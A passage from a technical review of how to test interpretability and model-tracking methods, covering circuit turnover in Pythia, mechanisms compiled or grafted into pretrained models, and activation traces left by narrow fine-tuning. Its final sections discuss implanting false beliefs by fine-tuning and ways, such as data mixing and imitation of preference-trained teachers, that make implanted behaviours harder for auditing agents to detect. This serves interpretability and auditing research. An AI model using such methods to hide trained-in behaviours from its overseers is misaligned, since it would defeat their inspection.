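Tigges and colleagues found that the heads in these roles changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after about 30 billion. Performance on the task stayed roughly the same. To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, they measured each step at many checkpoints by

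$$\frac{\text{effect of disabling the heads in the expected role}}{\text{effect of disabling every component that could act at that step}}.$$

This share should have fallen if different components had taken over a step and performed it differently. It stayed stable in every model they measured, generally above 50% and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. They conclude that the components changed but the algorithm stayed the same.

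The evidence for component turnover is good, and later work strengthens it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) disabled heads in Pythia 1B that had helped the model continue repeated patterns. Disabling them just after the ability formed lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. At the end of training, disabling the same heads had no more effect than disabling random heads from the same layers, while disabling the heads that supported the ability by then lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. Disabling heads at both times gives more convincing evidence than scoring how much each head resembles a name mover.

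The claim that the algorithm stayed the same is less secure. Tigges and colleagues identified the algorithm at the final checkpoint, then measured how much of it was present earlier, as Nanda and colleagues did with the final frequencies in modular addition. At each checkpoint, they included only heads that scored above 10% on a test for the expected role and whose removal hurt performance, so they were measuring heads that already fitted the description. A share of 50% also means the model could have another route to the answer, which could change unnoticed.

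Nobody planted these changes, so there is no independent record of when each one began or what stayed the same. Researchers have still begun to use the results as known answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) takes the roles of heads in Pythia-160M from this analysis to test AI agents that explain networks. All the name movers on its list are in layers 8 to 10. The list may be accurate for the final model, but it would be wrong for the part of training when head 6 of layer 4 was a name mover.

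A different circuit-finding method might also have produced a different history. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran two automatic methods on five models and six tasks. For the same model and task, the two methods' circuits shared on average only 23% of the components that appeared in either. One of the methods found circuits for different tasks that shared 56%. With this method, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit. Many of the components it found were ones the model needs for almost everything, so a tracking method could follow such a circuit accurately without revealing much about the task.

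Pretrained models show at least one other kind of change, in which heads stay in place but do something different, and the outputs change with them. Dahiya (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that for a period early in training, Pythia models favour the repeated name and so choose the wrong name more than half the time, even though their general prediction of text keeps improving. Dahiya identified heads that push the model towards the repeated name, and replaced a head's weights at an early checkpoint with its weights from the end of training. In three models, this produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that training eventually brings. Tigges and colleagues couldn't have seen this change, because they started measuring only once the whole circuit had formed.

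These cases fit the categories of component turnover and of a changed mechanism with different outputs, so they give the premise some support. Neither shows the hardest case, where one algorithm replaces another while the answers stay the same. Tigges and colleagues expect that more complex tasks, which allow more algorithms, may behave differently.

Researchers know about transitions in pretrained models mainly through methods like those under test. If every current method misses some kind of change, that kind will be missing from the list of known transitions, and the list will seem to match the testbeds well. Changes in behaviour offer a partial check because they can be seen without looking inside the model, as with the dip that Dahiya studied. For changes that don't affect behaviour, the only protection is to build testbeds that include kinds of change nobody has yet seen in a real model.

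### Writing a known mechanism into a pretrained model

Instead of arguing that a small testbed resembles a large model, experimenters can put a known mechanism into a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, did this with three RASP programs, which count the letter "x", add two numbers, and check whether several kinds of brackets balance. They compiled each program with Tracr and then trained GPT-2-large to imitate the compiled network, using the loss

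$$L = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{program}} + L_{\text{text}}.$$

The first term rewards correct answers. The second rewards the model when a linear map can recover the compiled network's activations from its residual stream, layer by layer. The third keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to the original ones.

They also made it hard for the model to solve the task in some other way. After the last layer that imitates the program, they kept the part of each activation that encodes the program's variables and swapped the rest with another example's. The trained models correctly solved 95.0% of addition, 99.2% of counting and 99.9% of bracket problems. Adding noise to the program's directions harmed performance much more than adding it to random directions, so the models did use the program's directions.

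The models still didn't follow the programs on all inputs. A program that counts x's should handle a string of only x's correctly, but the model got 21.9% of these right. Accuracy was 47.8% on additions with a long chain of carries, and at least 96.6% on every unusual test of the bracket checker. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the models don't represent the same variables on inputs far from their training data. An answer key based on the program would therefore be reliable only for inputs like those used in training.

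Tracr-Injection also gives linear probes an unfair advantage. Its loss directly rewards activations that a linear map can decode, so a linear probe is almost bound to succeed. That success would be weak evidence of how probes perform on a mechanism learned without such a loss.

Language models can now also write mechanisms into another network by setting or editing its weights directly, without gradient descent. This is called weight-space programming. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra could write a network that plays the game Breakout. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were nonzero. Two language models independently translated it back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers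 and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes small transformers that agents wrote for 13 algorithmic tasks. Every run with the strongest agent reached 100% accuracy on new examples. The network for greatest common divisors uses the subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm.

This makes it easy to produce many networks with known algorithms, but they have the same weaknesses as compiled ones. When Goworek and colleagues asked for a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program, the networks they got averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network. They say the relevance of written networks to trained ones still has to be established. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports that a single standard reinforcement learning update removed most of a written game-playing network's success. A series of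 training checkpoints that began with such a network would therefore mostly show it breaking.

Researchers can also write mechanisms into a pretrained model. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), an editing model received a language model's weights and 16 examples of a task. It could run the language model up to 50 times but couldn't compute gradients. Each unit it wrote works like a memory entry, supplying a stored value when the right context appears. Testers would know exactly which weights had changed and when. However, they would have only two states to compare, before and after the edit, and a memory lookup is a simple mechanism.

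The arithmetic circuits in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, published in November 2026, are far more elaborate. They add, subtract and multiply inside two pretrained models, Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B, which reached 99.17% and 100% accuracy on six-digit problems. The circuits never switched on in 11,134 tests on text that should not have activated them. Everything about them is known in advance, down to the individual weights, so they provide the most exact known answers available inside a modern language model.

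The added circuits may also be far too easy to find. The method widens the residual stream from $d$ dimensions to $d + K$ and places the circuit in the $K$ new ones. No weights connect these to the original dimensions in the parts of the network that process language. In the Qwen model, $K$ is 2,555, which almost doubles the width, and fewer than 0.06% of the widened model's weights belong to the circuit. A tracking method that compared the model before and after would find thousands of previously empty dimensions. It wouldn't have to separate the new mechanism from anything else, which is the main difficulty in an ordinary model.

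The separation has a good reason. To make room inside the original $d$ dimensions, the method would have to clear $K$ directions that the model already uses. If $P$ is the projection that removes them from an activation $h$, the average loss obeys

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - Ph\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{i=d-K+1}^{d} \sigma_i \;>\; 0,$$

where the $\sigma_i$ measure how much the activations vary along each principal direction, from largest to smallest. Even the $K$ least used directions carry something. When the study tried to fit the circuits into the original width, either the arithmetic or the model's language ability suffered.

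Testers could make the circuits somewhat harder to find by rotating the recorded activations, as Lindner and colleagues suggest for compiled networks, but the circuits' directions would still be perpendicular to everything the original model represents. A useful control would be a model widened by the same amount without a circuit. If a method also reports a new mechanism in the control, it has detected the widening.

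Chawla and Dhiman (2026) separate the two parts even more strictly in *LM²*. They trained a small story generator and compiled it into 40 extra layers placed before the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The extra layers add nothing on ordinary text, and Qwen's own layers add nothing while the generator is writing a story. The generator's arithmetic is known exactly, but its weights came from training, so nobody specified the algorithm it uses.

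The tester knows a grafted circuit's mechanism for certain, but that mechanism is unrealistically isolated. An injected program shares the model's own dimensions, but it only partly determines what the model does, so the known answer is less certain. Vergara-Browne and Soto suggest reducing this uncertainty by also training the model to reproduce the program's causal structure. Interchange training would do this, and the tester could then check the result as they would for a semi-synthetic network.

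### Traces of the fine-tuning itself

Experimenters make many test models by fine-tuning a pretrained model to acquire one new behaviour. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such fine-tuning can leave traces revealing the change. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the new behaviour and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

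The averages often revealed what the model had been trained on. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, they corresponded to words such as "culinary". When Minder, Dumas and colleagues added the averages back into the model's activations, it produced text similar to its training data. An AI agent that had this information and could send the models five prompts identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models. An agent with 50 prompts but without the information did so for 39%.

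They attribute this to overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with those of the original model. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, and predictions of ordinary text got better in two. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

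This is a problem for tests of tracking methods. If the fine-tuning adds a constant vector $\delta$ to an activation $h$, a frozen linear probe computes

$$w\cdot(h+\delta) = w\cdot h + w\cdot\delta.$$

A constant shift in activations between checkpoints moves every probe score by the same amount. The probe's accuracy can drop because its cut-off is now in the wrong place, even though it ranks the inputs as before and its AUROC hasn't changed. A tester might then mistake the shift for a new mechanism. CKA would ignore a perfectly constant shift because it first subtracts each unit's average. For other methods, testers can subtract the average difference between the checkpoints and check whether the method still reports a change.

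The trace remains detectable when the compared checkpoints are further apart. The agent did about equally well when the earlier model came from before any chat training, so the difference also included all of that training.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data is another possible remedy, but the evidence conflicts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones weakened the traces considerably, though sometimes the model also learned the new facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of both and held the strength of the behaviour fixed. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing made the behaviour harder to identify in two, easier in two, and about the same in four. The ranking of training methods by difficulty also changed from one base model to another, so testers can't rely on a method that produced a hard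 test on one model to do so on another.

Training a model to imitate another model's outputs worked more consistently. The hardest cases were students of teachers trained by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in only 5.6% of attempts on these students. But a student may reproduce its teacher's behaviour through a different mechanism, so testers who use imitation to avoid obvious traces would have to establish the student's mechanism anew.
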